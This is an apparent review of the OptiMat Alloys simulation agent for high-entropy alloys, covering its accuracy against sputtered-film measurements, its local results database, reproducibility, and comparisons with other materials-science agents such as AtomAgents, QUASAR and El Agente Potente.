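Uneven chemistry could explain both mismatches. Tungsten and molybdenum atoms are larger than those of the other four metals, so BCC crystals with more of them than the film's average would have a larger lattice than predicted, and HCP crystals with fewer would have a smaller one. Based on the sizes of the pure metals, a shift of 8 or 9 percentage points in tungsten and molybdenum content would bring the predictions to the near end of the measured range for both alloys. That is a large shift for the cobalt-rich alloy, which contains only 15.5% tungsten and molybdenum combined.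 But *Exploration of high-entropy alloys and metallic glasses* (Wang, Pethö and colleagues, 2026) reports chemical differences within the BCC columns of another sputtered six-metal film, where parts of the growing surface shadowed others from the arriving atoms.

The stiffness gap is larger for the cobalt-rich alloy than for the tungsten-rich one, and Hu and Turlo don't discuss it. The agent's predicted Young's modulus is 28–41% above the film's. Allowing for pores and heat in the same way lowers the prediction to 175–192 GPa, still above the highest measured value of 168 GPa. Dividing by a further 1.15, to allow for MACE's error for CoCrFeNi, would bring the cobalt-rich alloy's modulus into its measured range but put the tungsten-rich alloy's modulus below its measured range.

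### FCC or HCP?

The most important disagreement is about structure. The agent puts the free energy of the cobalt-rich alloy about 3 kJ/mol lower in FCC than in HCP at all temperatures from 0 to 600 K, yet the film is HCP. In the units used for formation energies, the difference is

$$\frac{3\ \text{kJ/mol}}{96.5\ \text{kJ/mol per eV}} \approx 0.031\ \text{eV/atom} = 31\ \text{meV/atom}$$

Hu and Turlo put the typical error of the potentials at about 30 meV/atom, based on the Matbench Discovery benchmark. FCC and HCP differ only in the order of their layers, so the errors for the two structures are not independent and much of the error should cancel. This makes the energy difference of 31 meV/atom between them more meaningful than it would be if the errors were independent.

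Other evidence suggests that the difference is too large. A stacking fault is a place where the order of the layers is wrong. In an FCC crystal, it amounts to a thin slice of HCP, so its energy per area follows roughly from the energy difference per atom, $\Delta E$, and the area $A$ that one atom occupies in a layer:

$$\gamma \approx \frac{2\,\Delta E}{A} = \frac{2 \times 31\ \text{meV}}{5.65\ \text{Å}^2} \approx 175\ \text{mJ/m}^2$$

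Nickel has a stacking-fault energy of about 125 mJ/m², and CoCrFeNi has one of about 30 mJ/m². It would be surprising if a cobalt-rich relative of CoCrFeNi had a much higher value than either. Wang and colleagues also found a very high density of stacking faults in the HCP crystals. This would be expected if the two stacking orders had similar energies, but fast growth can also produce faults.

The different sizes of the FCC and HCP cells may cause an error. The FCC cell has 48 atoms and the HCP cell has 54, so rounding to whole atoms prevents them from having exactly the same composition. If the tool rounds both in the same way, the FCC cell has 8.3% tungsten and 8.3% molybdenum, and the HCP cell has 7.4% and 9.3%. Tungsten atoms are bound about 2 eV more strongly than molybdenum atoms, so this difference alone lowers the energy of the FCC cell by about 19 meV/atom. With typical DFT energies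 for all six metals, the composition differences lower it by a total of 35 to 40 meV/atom, which is more than the reported preference for FCC.

Subtracting the energies of the pure metals from each cell would remove most of this effect. Hu and Turlo describe comparing Gibbs free energies directly and mention no such correction in the main text. If they made none, the FCC result could be an artefact of rounding. The result for the tungsten-rich alloy is safer, because that alloy's preference for BCC should be several times larger than any such shift.

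The fixed shape of the HCP cell does not explain the 31 meV/atom. The film's $c/a$ is about 1.64, compared with 1.633 in the model. An error of this size raises the energy by well under 1 meV/atom, and the ratio would have to be wrong by almost 9% to raise it by 31.

### The explanations and how to test them

Hu and Turlo suggest that residual stress, atoms trapped in unfavourable places during growth, or short-range order may have stabilised HCP in the film. They tested none of these explanations.

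Stress is the least likely of the three. Even a stress of 3 GPa stores only about 2 meV per atom, and most of that would be the same in FCC and HCP. Short-range order could matter more, with energy differences of around 10 meV per atom in related alloys, but it takes time to develop, and sputtered atoms have little time to order.

Trapping during growth is more plausible, since films often contain structures that a slowly cooled block of the same metal would not. In *Molecular dynamic simulation of multicomponent CoCrFeNiMn high-entropy alloy thin film deposition*, Kushnerov, Ryabtsev and Bashev (2026) simulated 50,000 atoms landing on aluminium. The resulting film contained FCC, BCC, HCP and amorphous regions, although the Cantor alloy normally solidifies as a single FCC phase. The simulated film grew 6.1 nanometres in 100 nanoseconds, many millions of times faster than a sputtered film,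 so its atoms had far less time to settle. Trapping would more easily explain a disordered mixture of FCC and HCP layers than a consistently HCP region of film.

The comparison between FCC and HCP leaves out compounds, so even a correct preference for FCC would not establish Hu and Turlo's suggestion that FCC is the equilibrium structure. *Structure, corrosion resistance and nanomechanical properties of CoCrFeNiX (X=Nb,Mo,B,Si) high entropy alloys* (2025) reports that CoCrFeNiMo contains an FCC phase and molybdenum-rich compounds. That alloy has 20% molybdenum, not far above the combined 15.5% of molybdenum and tungsten in the cobalt-rich alloy.

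A few calculations would show whether the FCC result is a model error:

- Hu and Turlo could repeat the comparison with identical numbers of each metal in the FCC and HCP cells. Relaxing the cells would take minutes and would show whether rounding caused the difference.
- The agent's recompute tool could run the same cells with ORB and NequIP. A change in the preferred structure would point to the potential.
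- DFT calculations on a few of these cells would show how accurate MACE's energy difference is, apart from any error in DFT itself.

Measurements could separate the effects of the film from the properties of the alloy. X-ray measurements at several tilt angles would give both the film's stress and the lattice constant it would have without that stress. Mapping the elements grain by grain in an electron microscope would test whether the composition is uneven. The most direct check would be to cast a solid piece of each alloy, heat it long enough to even out its composition, cool it quickly and measure its structure, lattice constant and stiffness. A cast piece would have few pores and little of the stress that comes from growing a film on silicon.

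Until then, the film can't be used both to confirm the predictions and to determine the strain. Hu and Turlo use the agent's lattice constants as the stress-free reference and attribute the differences to the film, which is reasonable only if the reference is already known to be accurate.

### Computing time per alloy

For each alloy, Hu and Turlo needed about 2 minutes to generate all 15 arrangements, 80 minutes for the elastic constants and 120 minutes for the heat-dependent properties. They conclude that hundreds of compositions are "feasible within days on a single GPU". Whether that is true depends on what the user wants to know:

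| Calculation for 15 arrangements | Time per alloy | Time for 100 alloys |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed crystals only | 2 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| With elastic constants | 82 minutes | 5.7 days |
| With heat-dependent properties as well | 202 minutes | 14 days |
| With free energies for a second structure too | About 4.6 hours | About 19 days |

The last row assumes 4 to 6 minutes for each additional 48-atom cell, the time Hu and Turlo give elsewhere. The claim holds for lattice constants and formation energies, but calculating the full set of properties for 300 alloys would take six weeks.

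Most users could save time by running three arrangements instead of 15. The full set for 100 alloys would then take just under three days, and the mean Young's modulus would be uncertain by only 3 or 4 GPa, much less than the differences between the potentials for CoCrFeNi.

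## How results are stored, reused and explained to the user

OptiMat Alloys saves every crystal it builds in a database on the user's computer, so the next person with the same question doesn't have to wait for the calculation to run again. Hu and Turlo call this a living database because it grows with use. Each of the two six-metal alloys took about three and a half hours to run on their graphics card.

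### What an entry contains

Each entry describes one supercell and its results with one potential. Fifteen random arrangements of the same alloy take up fifteen entries, and recomputing one of them with another potential creates a sixteenth.

| Part of the entry | Contents | What a search can use |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal | Positions of the relaxed atoms, cell, composition, structure type | Composition, structure type, number of atoms |
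| Basic properties | Energies, density, lattice constant, share of atoms that kept their structure | All of them |
| Stiffness, if requested | Elastic constants, averages for ordinary metal, values by direction | Nothing |
| Heat-dependent properties, if requested | Curves from 0 to 600 K | Values at 300 K, including bulk modulus and heat capacity |
| Origin | Potential and its version, settings, dates, link to a source entry | Name of the potential |

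The database has a searchable field for most results that are a single number, word or yes-or-no answer, so it is easy to search for FCC alloys with a density below 8 g/cm³. Longer results, such as the full table of elastic constants, go into a block of text attached to the entry. Young's modulus is not among the searchable fields that Hu and Turlo list, so to find every alloy with a modulus above 200 GPa, the program would have to open the entries one by one. That hardly matters with a few hundred entries, but it would slow down searches of a large shared database.

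Recomputed entries link to their source crystal, so anyone who later finds a fault in that crystal can trace the entries that depend on it.

Hu and Turlo write that every entry records the version of the potential and the simulation settings, but their detailed list of origin fields includes only the potential, the source link and the dates. The report the agent writes on request includes the version and the settings, so it makes sense to ask for one before relying on a result.

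### Searching or generating

A search returns a stored result almost instantly, while a request to generate an alloy always adds a new crystal with its own random arrangement of atoms. Searches accept any composition within a set tolerance, because a whole number of atoms rarely matches a target composition exactly. If the tolerance were one percentage point and a user raised the chromium content in steps of 1%, the agent could return the same entry for two neighbouring steps, and chromium would seem to have no effect. The composition stored with each result would reveal the repeated entry.

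Updating the software also leaves stored results unchanged. If the developers fixed a mistake in the stiffness calculation, searches would still return the old, wrong values until someone recalculated them. To exclude these entries, the agent would need a record of which version of its own code produced each one, as well as which version of the potential.

### 491 structures in six months

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Hu and Turlo's own database grew to 491 structures. They added about nine a day on 54 active days, using a few hundred hours of graphics-card time in total. They estimate that one dedicated researcher could add hundreds of entries a week. This is realistic because a 500-atom crystal and its elastic constants take half an hour to calculate, so one card running day and night would finish 336 a week.

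Their breakdown by number of metals doesn't quite add up:

| Metals in the alloy | Entries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 127 |
| 3 | 28 |
| 4 | 136 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 6 or more | 166 |
| Sum | 487 |

These categories cover every possible alloy, so four entries are missing. The counts by structure type (360 FCC, 65 BCC and 61 HCP) add up to 486, but the other five entries could be simple cubic or diamond crystals, which the agent also supports.

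The counts for individual elements are a bigger problem. Hu and Turlo report 125 entries with copper, 117 with nickel, 44 with chromium, 42 with iron and 35 with cobalt. But their CoCrFeNi test produced 120 crystals that each contain nickel, chromium, iron and cobalt, and the comparison with the sputtered film added 60 more with the same four metals. If all of these roughly 180 crystals are in the database, even the nickel count is too low, and the cobalt count is too low by a factor of about five.

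The size categories suggest that the test crystals are in the database, because the 136 four-metal entries would be hard to explain without them. The categories also cast doubt on the element counts. The entries in the table contain at least 1,952 metals, counting each metal once per entry, and copper and nickel account for 242 of these. If no other metal were more common than chromium, at least 39 of them would have to appear about as often as chromium does. Hu and Turlo may have counted the elements in an earlier or smaller version of the database.

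The mistake doesn't affect any computed property, but it makes the element counts useless as a guide to what the database covers. The total of 491 entries is also a poor guide. If that total includes the 180 test crystals, more than a third of the entries describe just three alloys, and the database contains at most 314 different ones. Hu and Turlo say that their contribution is the architecture, not the current scale. All the entries date from development and testing, so they don't show whether other users would build a useful collection.

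### How FAIR the database is

Mark Wilkinson and colleagues published the FAIR principles in 2016 as guidelines for sharing research data. The letters stand for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Hu and Turlo put the word in their preprint's title and argue that every entry meets all four principles. The local database meets some parts of them much better than others:

| Principle | What it asks for | What the local database offers | What is still needed |
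|---|---|---|---|
| Findable | A permanent identifier and an entry in a searchable index | A random identifier and searchable properties | An index that outsiders can search |
| Accessible | A standard way to retrieve data by identifier | Access on the user's own computer | A way for outsiders to request an entry |
| Interoperable | Formats and terms that other programs understand | Crystals in common file formats, tables as CSV files | A common format for stiffness and heat data |
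| Reusable | A clear licence and a full account of the data's origin | Potential, settings and source entry | A licence for each entry |

A company can restrict access to its data and still follow the FAIR principles, as long as others can learn that the data exist and how to ask for them. A database on one laptop gives others no way to learn this. Hu and Turlo still count it as accessible, partly because they plan to connect local databases later.

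The OptiMat Alloys paper also says that "asking a question is the FAIR data deposition event", meaning that users no longer have to upload their results. For now, though, asking a question produces a well-documented private record. This is still valuable because the agent records settings at the start, and researchers often lose track of them long before they decide to publish.

A public archive would provide most of what the local database lacks. Hu and Turlo's record on Materials Cloud, for example, has a permanent identifier and an open licence. Its title includes the phrase "a FAIR, living database", but the preprint mentions the record only as the source of the DFT reference calculations. The record's description doesn't mention the 491 structures, so there is no good evidence that they are public. Even if they were, an archived copy would not grow with each new question, so someone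 would have to deposit a new version from time to time.

### Merging the databases of several laboratories

Hu and Turlo want separate laboratories to be able to combine their databases. If each one numbered its entries 1, 2, 3 and so on, two laboratories would soon have different crystals with the same number. OptiMat Alloys therefore gives each crystal a UUID4, a standard type of identifier with 122 random bits. That allows $N = 2^{122}$, or about 5 × 10³⁶, different values. For $n$ entries, the probability that any two share an identifier is roughly

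$$p \approx \frac{n^2}{2N}$$

For a billion entries, this comes to about 10⁻¹⁹. The laboratories don't need a central office to assign identifiers, and links between entries still work after a merger because they use the same identifiers.

A shared online database was under development when Hu and Turlo wrote the preprint. In November, AZoM reported that the agent stores results for "traceability, reuse, and future benchmarking or refinement". That description also fits the local database, so it is not evidence that the shared one has opened.

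Unique identifiers prevent two crystals from being confused, but they don't show whether the entries are correct or comparable. Hu and Turlo argue that the entries are consistent because the agent always uses the same procedures, and that nobody has to check each record by hand. This is mostly true within one installation, but users can choose the potential and the cell size, the agent can loosen the limit at which relaxation stops, and anyone can edit the source code. Laboratories may also run different versions.

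The choice of potential matters most when laboratories combine their results. ORB and MACE give bulk moduli for CoCrFeNi that differ by 29 GPa, so if one laboratory used ORB and another used MACE, a combined search could show a difference that large between two equally stiff alloys. A shared database should therefore separate results by potential and version by default, and average only entries with compatible settings.

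It would also need independent checks. The operators could use the existing tests for collapsed crystals and unstable vibrations to exclude suspicious entries from averages without deleting them. They could also recompute a random sample to detect altered code or faulty hardware. Relaxing 5% of 10,000 new entries again would take one graphics card 25 to 58 hours. If a laboratory changed an entry after sharing it, both versions would have the same identifier, so the operators would have to decide which to keep.

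If the agent misunderstood a request and took percentages by weight for percentages of atoms, the user would get results for the wrong alloy, but the stored entry would still be correct for the composition listed in it.

Hu and Turlo expect the total to grow in proportion to the number of participating groups. The number of entries might, but the range of alloys covered would grow more slowly, because many groups would start with the same popular alloys and a hundredth arrangement of CoCrFeNi would add almost nothing. Users would also need to choose what to share, because a company would reveal which alloys it was considering if every question automatically led to a public entry.

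### A comparison without new calculations

To show the benefit of stored results, Hu and Turlo asked the agent to compare the elastic properties of their tungsten-rich six-metal alloy with those of CoCrFeNi. They had simulated the two alloys for different purposes. Without starting any new simulations, the agent found both in the database, averaged over ten stored arrangements of each, and returned a table with a written interpretation.

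Hu and Turlo report the full results that the agent had to interpret for the two alloys, with 15 arrangements of each. The six-metal alloy's shear modulus, Poisson's ratio and Pugh ratio can be calculated from its other two moduli.

| Property (MACE) | CoCrFeNi, FCC | Tungsten-rich alloy, BCC |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus (GPa) | 173 | 258 |
| Shear modulus (GPa) | 87 | 88 |
| Young's modulus (GPa) | 225 | 236 |
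| Zener ratio (1 means equally stiff in all directions) | 2.97 | 1.83 |
| Poisson's ratio | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Pugh ratio | 1.98 | 2.95 |

The agent correctly reported that the bulk modulus of the six-metal alloy was 48% higher than that of CoCrFeNi. The request had specified the MACE potential for the comparison. If the agent had compared the six-metal alloy's MACE result with an ORB result for CoCrFeNi, the increase would have appeared to be 79%. An experimenter who doesn't know that potentials differ this much would have no reason to specify one.

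The written interpretation was less reliable. Poisson's ratio and the Pugh ratio always agree on ductility, and both are higher for the six-metal alloy. Yet Hu and Turlo report that the language model drew contradictory conclusions from them.

Hu and Turlo suggest retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy. Before the language model answers, a program would search reference texts for relevant passages and add them to the model's input. For this question, it might find a passage explaining that higher values of both ratios suggest a more ductile metal.

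This could help, but the rule is in many textbooks and papers, so it was probably in the model's training data, and the model still failed to apply it. It could fail again even when given the passage. Following Hu and Turlo's approach of putting expertise into the tools would be more dependable. The code already contains the Pugh threshold of 1.75, so it could compare both alloys with that value and return a fixed statement, such as "both above the threshold, the second alloy further above it", for the language model to include in its answer.

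Even a consistent interpretation could be wrong. Both indicators suggest that the six-metal alloy is more ductile than CoCrFeNi, which stretches a long way before it breaks. But three quarters of the six-metal alloy's atoms are tungsten, molybdenum or chromium, and tungsten and chromium are usually brittle at room temperature. Pure tungsten, with a Pugh ratio of about 1.9, would also pass the agent's ductility test. Reference texts would be more useful if they also explained when this test fails.

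Hu and Turlo give this one example and no error rate. Their ten-task test of language models measured whether the models called the right tools, but a model could do that and still explain the results badly. They could test the explanations by giving each model several dozen pairs of alloys with known properties and having experts mark the written comparisons. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but without such a test, users can't tell how many remain.

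The wording matters for users without simulation training because it is the part they can read most easily. A contradiction alerts attentive readers to a mistake they might miss in a smooth explanation.

Users can reduce the risk by relying on the table and treating the text as a suggestion. The agent's downloadable report is safer to share than the chat because Hu and Turlo don't list the language model's interpretation among its contents. They don't list it among the database fields either, so a faulty explanation doesn't spread to later users through the database.

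### Repeating a result

To reproduce an ordinary simulation, a researcher needs the program, its settings and the starting structure. An agent adds a language model that may change without notice. Hu and Turlo point out that no standard format yet records everything that an agent's result depends on. For OptiMat Alloys, a complete record would include the following:

| What to record | Why it matters |
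|---|---|
| Exact name and version of the potential | "ORB v3" alone is ambiguous, because it comes in two forms |
| Positions and elements of all atoms | A new search would produce a different random arrangement |
| Versions of the agent's code and its software libraries | A corrected or altered procedure can change the result |
| Settings such as cell size and the force limit for relaxation | The user or the agent may have changed the defaults |
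| Tool calls with their inputs | They show what the agent actually calculated |
| Language model, its version and prompt, and the conversation | They influence the choice of tools and the written interpretation |

The origin fields that Hu and Turlo describe identify the potential and any source crystal, but they don't include the conversation or the sequence of tool calls. Adding both would take little space. The tool calls would be especially useful because a researcher could use them with the stored crystal to repeat the physics calculations without any language model, even if the original one no longer existed.

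A calculation repeated from the same stored crystal, with the same software and potential, should give the same numbers except for small rounding differences between computers. If it starts from a new random arrangement instead, the results should agree within the normal scatter. For 500-atom CoCrFeNi with MACE, the formation energy has a standard deviation of about 1 meV/atom, so results from two runs will usually differ by 1 or 2 meV/atom. A difference of 10 meV/atom would suggest that something else had changed, such as the potential.

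Hu and Turlo distribute the agent as a Docker container, a package that includes the program and the libraries it needs. Archiving the exact container preserves most of the software, but not a language model that runs in the cloud. To preserve the model too, a researcher can use a local one and archive its file. Even then, the explanation may differ between runs, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

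## How other simulation agents compare, and the step to a real alloy

Hu and Turlo compared OptiMat Alloys with 20 other agents for materials science and chemistry. Thirteen can simulate atoms or electrons. The other seven predict properties from existing data, search for knowledge or direct laboratory experiments.

### How hard the agents are to install

Hu and Turlo scored each agent from 1 to 10 for how difficult it would be for a non-expert to install:

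| Score | What installation involves | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, because the agent runs on a website | Aitomia, AutoSolvateWeb |
| 2 | A ready-made program or container, no coding | OptiMat Alloys, LangSim |
| 3–4 | One installation command and little configuration | – |
| 5–6 | Several packages or a complicated environment | – |
| 7–8 | Compiling source code, setting up a database or using a supercomputer | AtomAgents and LAMMPS-Agents (both 8) |
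| 9–10 | Special hardware or proprietary software | None |

The 20 agents averaged 4.8. The website-based ones are the easiest to start with, but none of the ones Hu and Turlo describe does the same job as OptiMat Alloys. Aitomia and AutoSolvateWeb simulate molecules. AGAPI-Agents covers crystals but limits some calculations to 50 atoms.

Hu and Turlo devised the scale, assigned the scores and gave their own agent one of the best. They report no trial in which beginners tried to install the agents, so the scores are informed opinions. In *QUASAR*, Yang and Evans (2026) present a general simulation agent and compare it with three others, judging some of the same software differently from Hu and Turlo. They list LAMMPS-Agents as available in a ready-made container, though only for particular supercomputers. QUASAR itself comes in a container for any platform, which seems to fit the description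 of a 2, but Hu and Turlo give that score to only two other agents, perhaps because QUASAR's standard interface is a command line. Yang and Evans also favour their own system, crediting QUASAR with "real-world research" and all three competitors with "textbook demonstrations" in their table.

The score also covers only installation. Hu and Turlo estimate that agents like theirs could raise the share of researchers able to contribute simulations from 5–15% to 85–95%. But a researcher who can start the program may still not notice a bulk modulus that is far too low.

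Running everything locally is easier than the first tests suggested. The tool descriptions and the agent's prompt fill about 87% of a 4,096-token context window. Hu and Turlo have since made 32,768 tokens the default, which takes only about 0.8 GB more graphics memory, so the same 16 GB workstation can handle longer conversations without a cloud service. Their discussion section still describes local models as suitable only for simple questions, but the newer test is the better guide. The agent doesn't need a data-centre card, though one would allow larger language models and larger crystals.

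### Whether other agents keep their results

Hu and Turlo's main criticism of the 20 agents is that none of them "writes computed results to a persistent, shared database". They say the agents either discard their results or can only read from a database that someone else maintains.

According to Yang and Evans, QUASAR saves summaries of each run as text files on the user's computer, keeps the inputs and explanations, and can use them in later runs. Hu and Turlo are therefore too harsh in naming it as an agent that discards its results after a session. However, a folder of summaries is a poor substitute for a database that can list every FCC alloy below a certain density.

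OptiMat Alloys would have failed the same test. Its database is persistent, but each copy is local to one user. Its advantage over QUASAR is that it stores every result in the same searchable format.

Newer agents are narrowing this gap. *El Agente Potente* (Ko, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from September that can save selected records of how it obtained a result in a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them. Saving is optional, whereas OptiMat Alloys does it every time.

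### MIT's agents for alloys

AtomAgents, from MIT, has the same broad purpose as OptiMat Alloys but divides the work among ten language-model agents. *Automating alloy design and discovery with physics-aware multimodal multiagent AI* (Ghafarollahi and Buehler, 2025) describes a planner that drafts the steps, a critic that revises them, an engineer that runs simulations, a coder that writes Python and another agent that interprets plots.

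AtomAgents and OptiMat Alloys differ in their number of agents, but humans wrote the physics procedures in both. AtomAgents runs its simulations with LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program. Ghafarollahi and Buehler found that the language models of the time, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, were bad at writing LAMMPS scripts, so they wrote the scripts themselves and gave them to the agents as functions.

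The two agents differ more in how they model the physics. AtomAgents relies on older potentials that specialists fitted to particular metals, so a new combination of metals may require a potential that doesn't exist. OptiMat Alloys avoids this problem by using universal potentials. But AtomAgents can calculate surface energies and the energy barriers that atoms must cross to rearrange. OptiMat Alloys can do neither, and it runs all its simulations at absolute zero.

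*Rapid and Automated Alloy Design* (Ghafarollahi and Buehler, 2024) describes a follow-up system that goes further towards predicting strength. It uses a neural network trained to predict two quantities directly for BCC alloys of niobium, molybdenum and tantalum. The first is the Peierls barrier, the energy a dislocation must overcome to move from one row of atoms to the next. The second is how strongly individual atoms of the alloy attract or repel a screw dislocation, the type that largely controls the strength of BCC metals. These quantities are more informative than elastic constants about when a metal bends permanently, but the network covers only those three metals, whereas OptiMat Alloys accepts almost any.

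### Molecular dynamics at Argonne

LAMMPS-Agents, from Argonne National Laboratory, automates molecular dynamics, which can follow atoms as a metal heats up, melts or deforms. According to Yang and Evans, specialised agents build the structure, find a potential, run LAMMPS and analyse the result. The test cases include silicon and alloys of copper with gold or nickel. Argonne announced its system of agents in August and gave much the same reason for building it as Empa did, that the method is powerful but too few researchers can use it.

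Finding a potential automatically is convenient but risky, because a potential fitted to the melting of copper may give a poor value for its stiffness. *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes another LAMMPS agent, which can choose a potential or accept one from the user. Its tests used GPT-5 and compared results for aluminium with those of an existing Python toolkit. Aluminium is a sensible first test because specialists have studied its potentials for decades, but a user with an unfamiliar five-metal alloy would have far fewer potentials to choose from.

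### El Agente Potente and competing phases

El Agente Potente, from a team based mainly at the University of Toronto, uses universal potentials, as OptiMat Alloys does, but covers molecules, surfaces and chemical reactions as well as crystals. For standard tasks it follows a typed execution graph, a network of steps that each have defined types of input and output data. The language model plans the work and chooses which calculations each structure needs, and ordinary Python code runs them.

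Ko and colleagues tested whether the agent adds any randomness. They calculated the stiffness and heat capacity of 500 crystals five times with the agent and five times with a hand-written script, using the same MACE potential. The results were practically identical. Calculations for one crystal, a compound of ytterbium, zinc and phosphorus, sometimes failed in both versions, and the agent recorded the failure and carried on with the other crystals. This is good evidence that a language model can manage a large batch of calculations without affecting the numbers, but it doesn't show that the numbers are right, because both versions used the same potential.

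El Agente Potente can also compare a candidate material with competing phases, which OptiMat Alloys can't do. It retrieves known compounds of the same elements from the Materials Project and recalculates their energies with the potential it used for the candidate. The distance from stability is then

$$\Delta E = E_{\text{candidate}} - \min_{f} \sum_p f_p E_p$$

where $E_p$ is the energy per atom of phase $p$, and the fractions $f_p$ have to add up to the candidate's composition. If the pure elements were the only competitors, this would be the formation energy. Adding compounds makes the test stricter. In one demonstration, the agent proposed five perovskites, crystals with a common three-part formula, as possible materials for solar cells. They lay 15 to 58 meV/atom above the most stable combination of phases, so none was stable at absolute zero according to the potential.

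A function like this would be a useful addition to OptiMat Alloys. For CoCrFeNi, it would test the alloy against compounds such as the σ phase, if the database contained suitable versions of them, as well as the four pure metals. The user would still have to add the entropy of mixing.

### Fixed procedures or new code

Yang and Evans reject the principle behind OptiMat Alloys, arguing that an agent with a fixed set of tools can only follow instructions and struggles with anything its developers didn't anticipate. Their system, QUASAR, uses one agent to plan, a second to write and run the simulations, and a third to check the results and send poor ones back. The second agent works directly with open-source programs for DFT, molecular dynamics and other methods, and can install more software when a user asks.

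Hu and Turlo take the opposite view and want to keep the critical settings out of the language model's control. Each approach suits a different kind of work. OptiMat Alloys has no tool that can calculate an alloy's melting point. A user can ask QUASAR for it, but then has to check which method, potential and cell size the agent chose.

El Agente Potente combines the two approaches. When no standard workflow fits, a coding agent writes a new Python program that calls tested functions where they exist. Ko and colleagues used this mode to compare three universal potentials on 1,000 crystals with known stiffness:

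| Average error (GPa) | Bulk modulus | Shear modulus |
|---|---|---|
| MatterSim | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| MACE | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| ORB v3 | 16.9 | 13.9 |

All 3,000 calculations finished. The MACE and ORB models are closely related to those in OptiMat Alloys, and on average they are almost equally accurate. ORB's bulk modulus for CoCrFeNi is 28 GPa below the most comparable DFT value, which is therefore an unusually large error.

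In another demonstration, Ko and colleagues asked for a simulation of a small molecule that can fold in several ways, but deliberately did not specify which movements to track. The coding agent chose the two bond rotations that chemists normally use and found the known shapes. With fixed tools, someone would have had to make this choice in advance. However, the molecule is a standard textbook example, so the answer was probably in the language model's training data.

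Ko and colleagues also compared their fixed workflow with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which they gave written instructions for atomistic simulation. Each system calculated five times how much carbon dioxide the porous crystal HKUST-1 absorbs.

| | El Agente Potente | Claude Code | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide absorbed (mmol/g) | 1.88 ± 0.12 | 1.25 ± 0.57 | 4.1–4.2 |
| Heat released (kJ/mol) | 22.8 ± 0.5 | 13.8 ± 0.8 | 20–30 |
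| Language-model cost per run | $0.15 | $0.64 | – |

The uptake varied by 6% between runs of the fixed workflow and by 46% between runs of Claude Code, which built its procedure from scratch each time. Claude Code considered relaxing the crystal first in only two of its five runs, and decided against it in one of those. A user who ran Claude Code once would not have seen how much the answer depended on such choices.

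The averages are weak evidence of which agent is more accurate, because the two agents used different potentials and sampling methods, and the simulations were short. Still, in a typical run, the fixed workflow computed an uptake less than half the measured value, with an error bar of only 6%. It repeated this error consistently, and the fixed procedures of OptiMat Alloys could do the same.

The cost comparison leaves out the cost of building the fixed workflow. Each run saves about 49 cents, so a workflow that took $500 of a developer's time would need around 1,000 runs to pay for itself. That is realistic for a laboratory that screens alloys, and consistent results are worth more than the savings. An agent that writes its own code makes more sense for a one-off question.

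### Benchmarks for simulation agents

No common test yet shows which simulation agent is best. Hu and Turlo say so for the field as a whole, and *El Agente Quntur* (2026) for quantum chemistry. Developers therefore write their own. Yang and Evans tested QUASAR on nine tasks at three levels of difficulty, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

| Level | Task | QUASAR's result | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
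| Routine | Settings that make copper's energy accurate to 1 meV/atom | Below 0.6 meV | 1 meV |
| Routine | Density of water | 0.998 g/cm³ | 0.997 g/cm³ |
| Routine | Empty space in a porous crystal | 79.9% | About 80% |
| Workflow | Band gap of nickel oxide | 2.72, 2.57 and 4.18 eV | 4.0 eV |
| Workflow | Carbon dioxide absorbed by another porous crystal | 5.98 mmol/g | 5–7 mmol/g |
| Workflow | Melting point of aluminium | 934.5 K | 933.5 K |
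| Research | Best of three light-driven catalysts | The sodium compound | Same, in a published study |
| Research | Better of two crystals for separating xenon from krypton | The version with bromine | Unpublished experiments |
| Research | Properties of a computer-designed porous crystal | Stiff, absorbs almost no carbon dioxide | None |

Yang and Evans give no overall score. The results are impressive for a small, cheap model, but nine tasks are too few to establish an error rate. The language model may also have known some of the answers from its training data. They acknowledge this problem for the second level and added the third to avoid it. But nobody knows the answers to some tasks, such as the one on the computer-designed crystal, so there they could only judge whether the method and result looked reasonable.

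Nickel oxide shows how an agent can go wrong. Its band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, is hard to calculate. QUASAR first used the correction that most papers use and got 2.72 eV, about a third below the measured value of 4.0 eV. It switched to a more accurate method only after one or two further rounds of automatic improvement. Yang and Evans present this as a success for the feedback loop, but a researcher studying a new material would have no measured value to show that the first result was wrong and another round was necessary.

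The QUASAR paper describes two other kinds of failure. First, a program can reach its maximum number of steps and stop normally without having found a stable answer, so QUASAR inspects long calculations every 15 minutes by default. Second, the agent sometimes skips a step that causes trouble and continues with the rest. A language model's mistakes can therefore produce results that look sound to anyone but an expert. OptiMat Alloys prevents steps from being skipped within a tool, but it can still start with the wrong composition or explain the results wrongly at the end.

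Other developers have useful ideas for a common test. *Aitomia* (2025) reports running each task ten times and marks which tasks the developers had seen while building the agent. *El Agente Quntur* grades each stage separately, from the plan to the final report, and records the reasons for every lost point. *GENIUS*, by Soleymanibrojeni, Aydin and colleagues, presents an agent that prepares DFT calculations. Its input files ran to completion for about 80% of 295 requests, often after the system repaired them itself. That test is far larger than QUASAR's, but running to completion doesn't guarantee that a calculation is correct.

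The newest systems, such as *ChatAtom* (November 2026), also come with their own prompts and reference values. Until several agents answer the same questions, their scores will reflect each developer's choice of tasks more than they help users choose an agent. A fair test for alloys would include compositions with unpublished measurements, repeat each request, and count answers that are wrong but look normal.

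### From a calculation to a proposed alloy

OptiMat Alloys calculates the properties of compositions that a user names. Discovering an alloy means starting from the desired properties, finding a composition that has them, and then making it. Hu and Turlo report no alloy that a user first found through the agent and then made. The two six-metal compositions they studied were already present in a sputtered film.

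Peivaste and Belouettar (2026), in *From Phase Prediction to Phase Design*, built an agent that does propose high-entropy alloys. The user specifies a structure, such as FCC, and a language model suggests compositions. A classifier trained on experimental records then estimates which structure each would form, and the language model adjusts its suggestions. The classifier was right for 94.7% of alloys in a separate test set. Because it was trained on data from real samples, it covers some effects that simulations of a perfect crystal leave out.

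Peivaste and Belouettar counted a suggestion as a "rediscovery" if it was chemically close to a known alloy they had kept out of the classifier's training data. The agent succeeded with 38% of its suggestions for FCC alloys, 18% for BCC and 38% for mixtures of the two, and did better than random search and a standard optimisation method.

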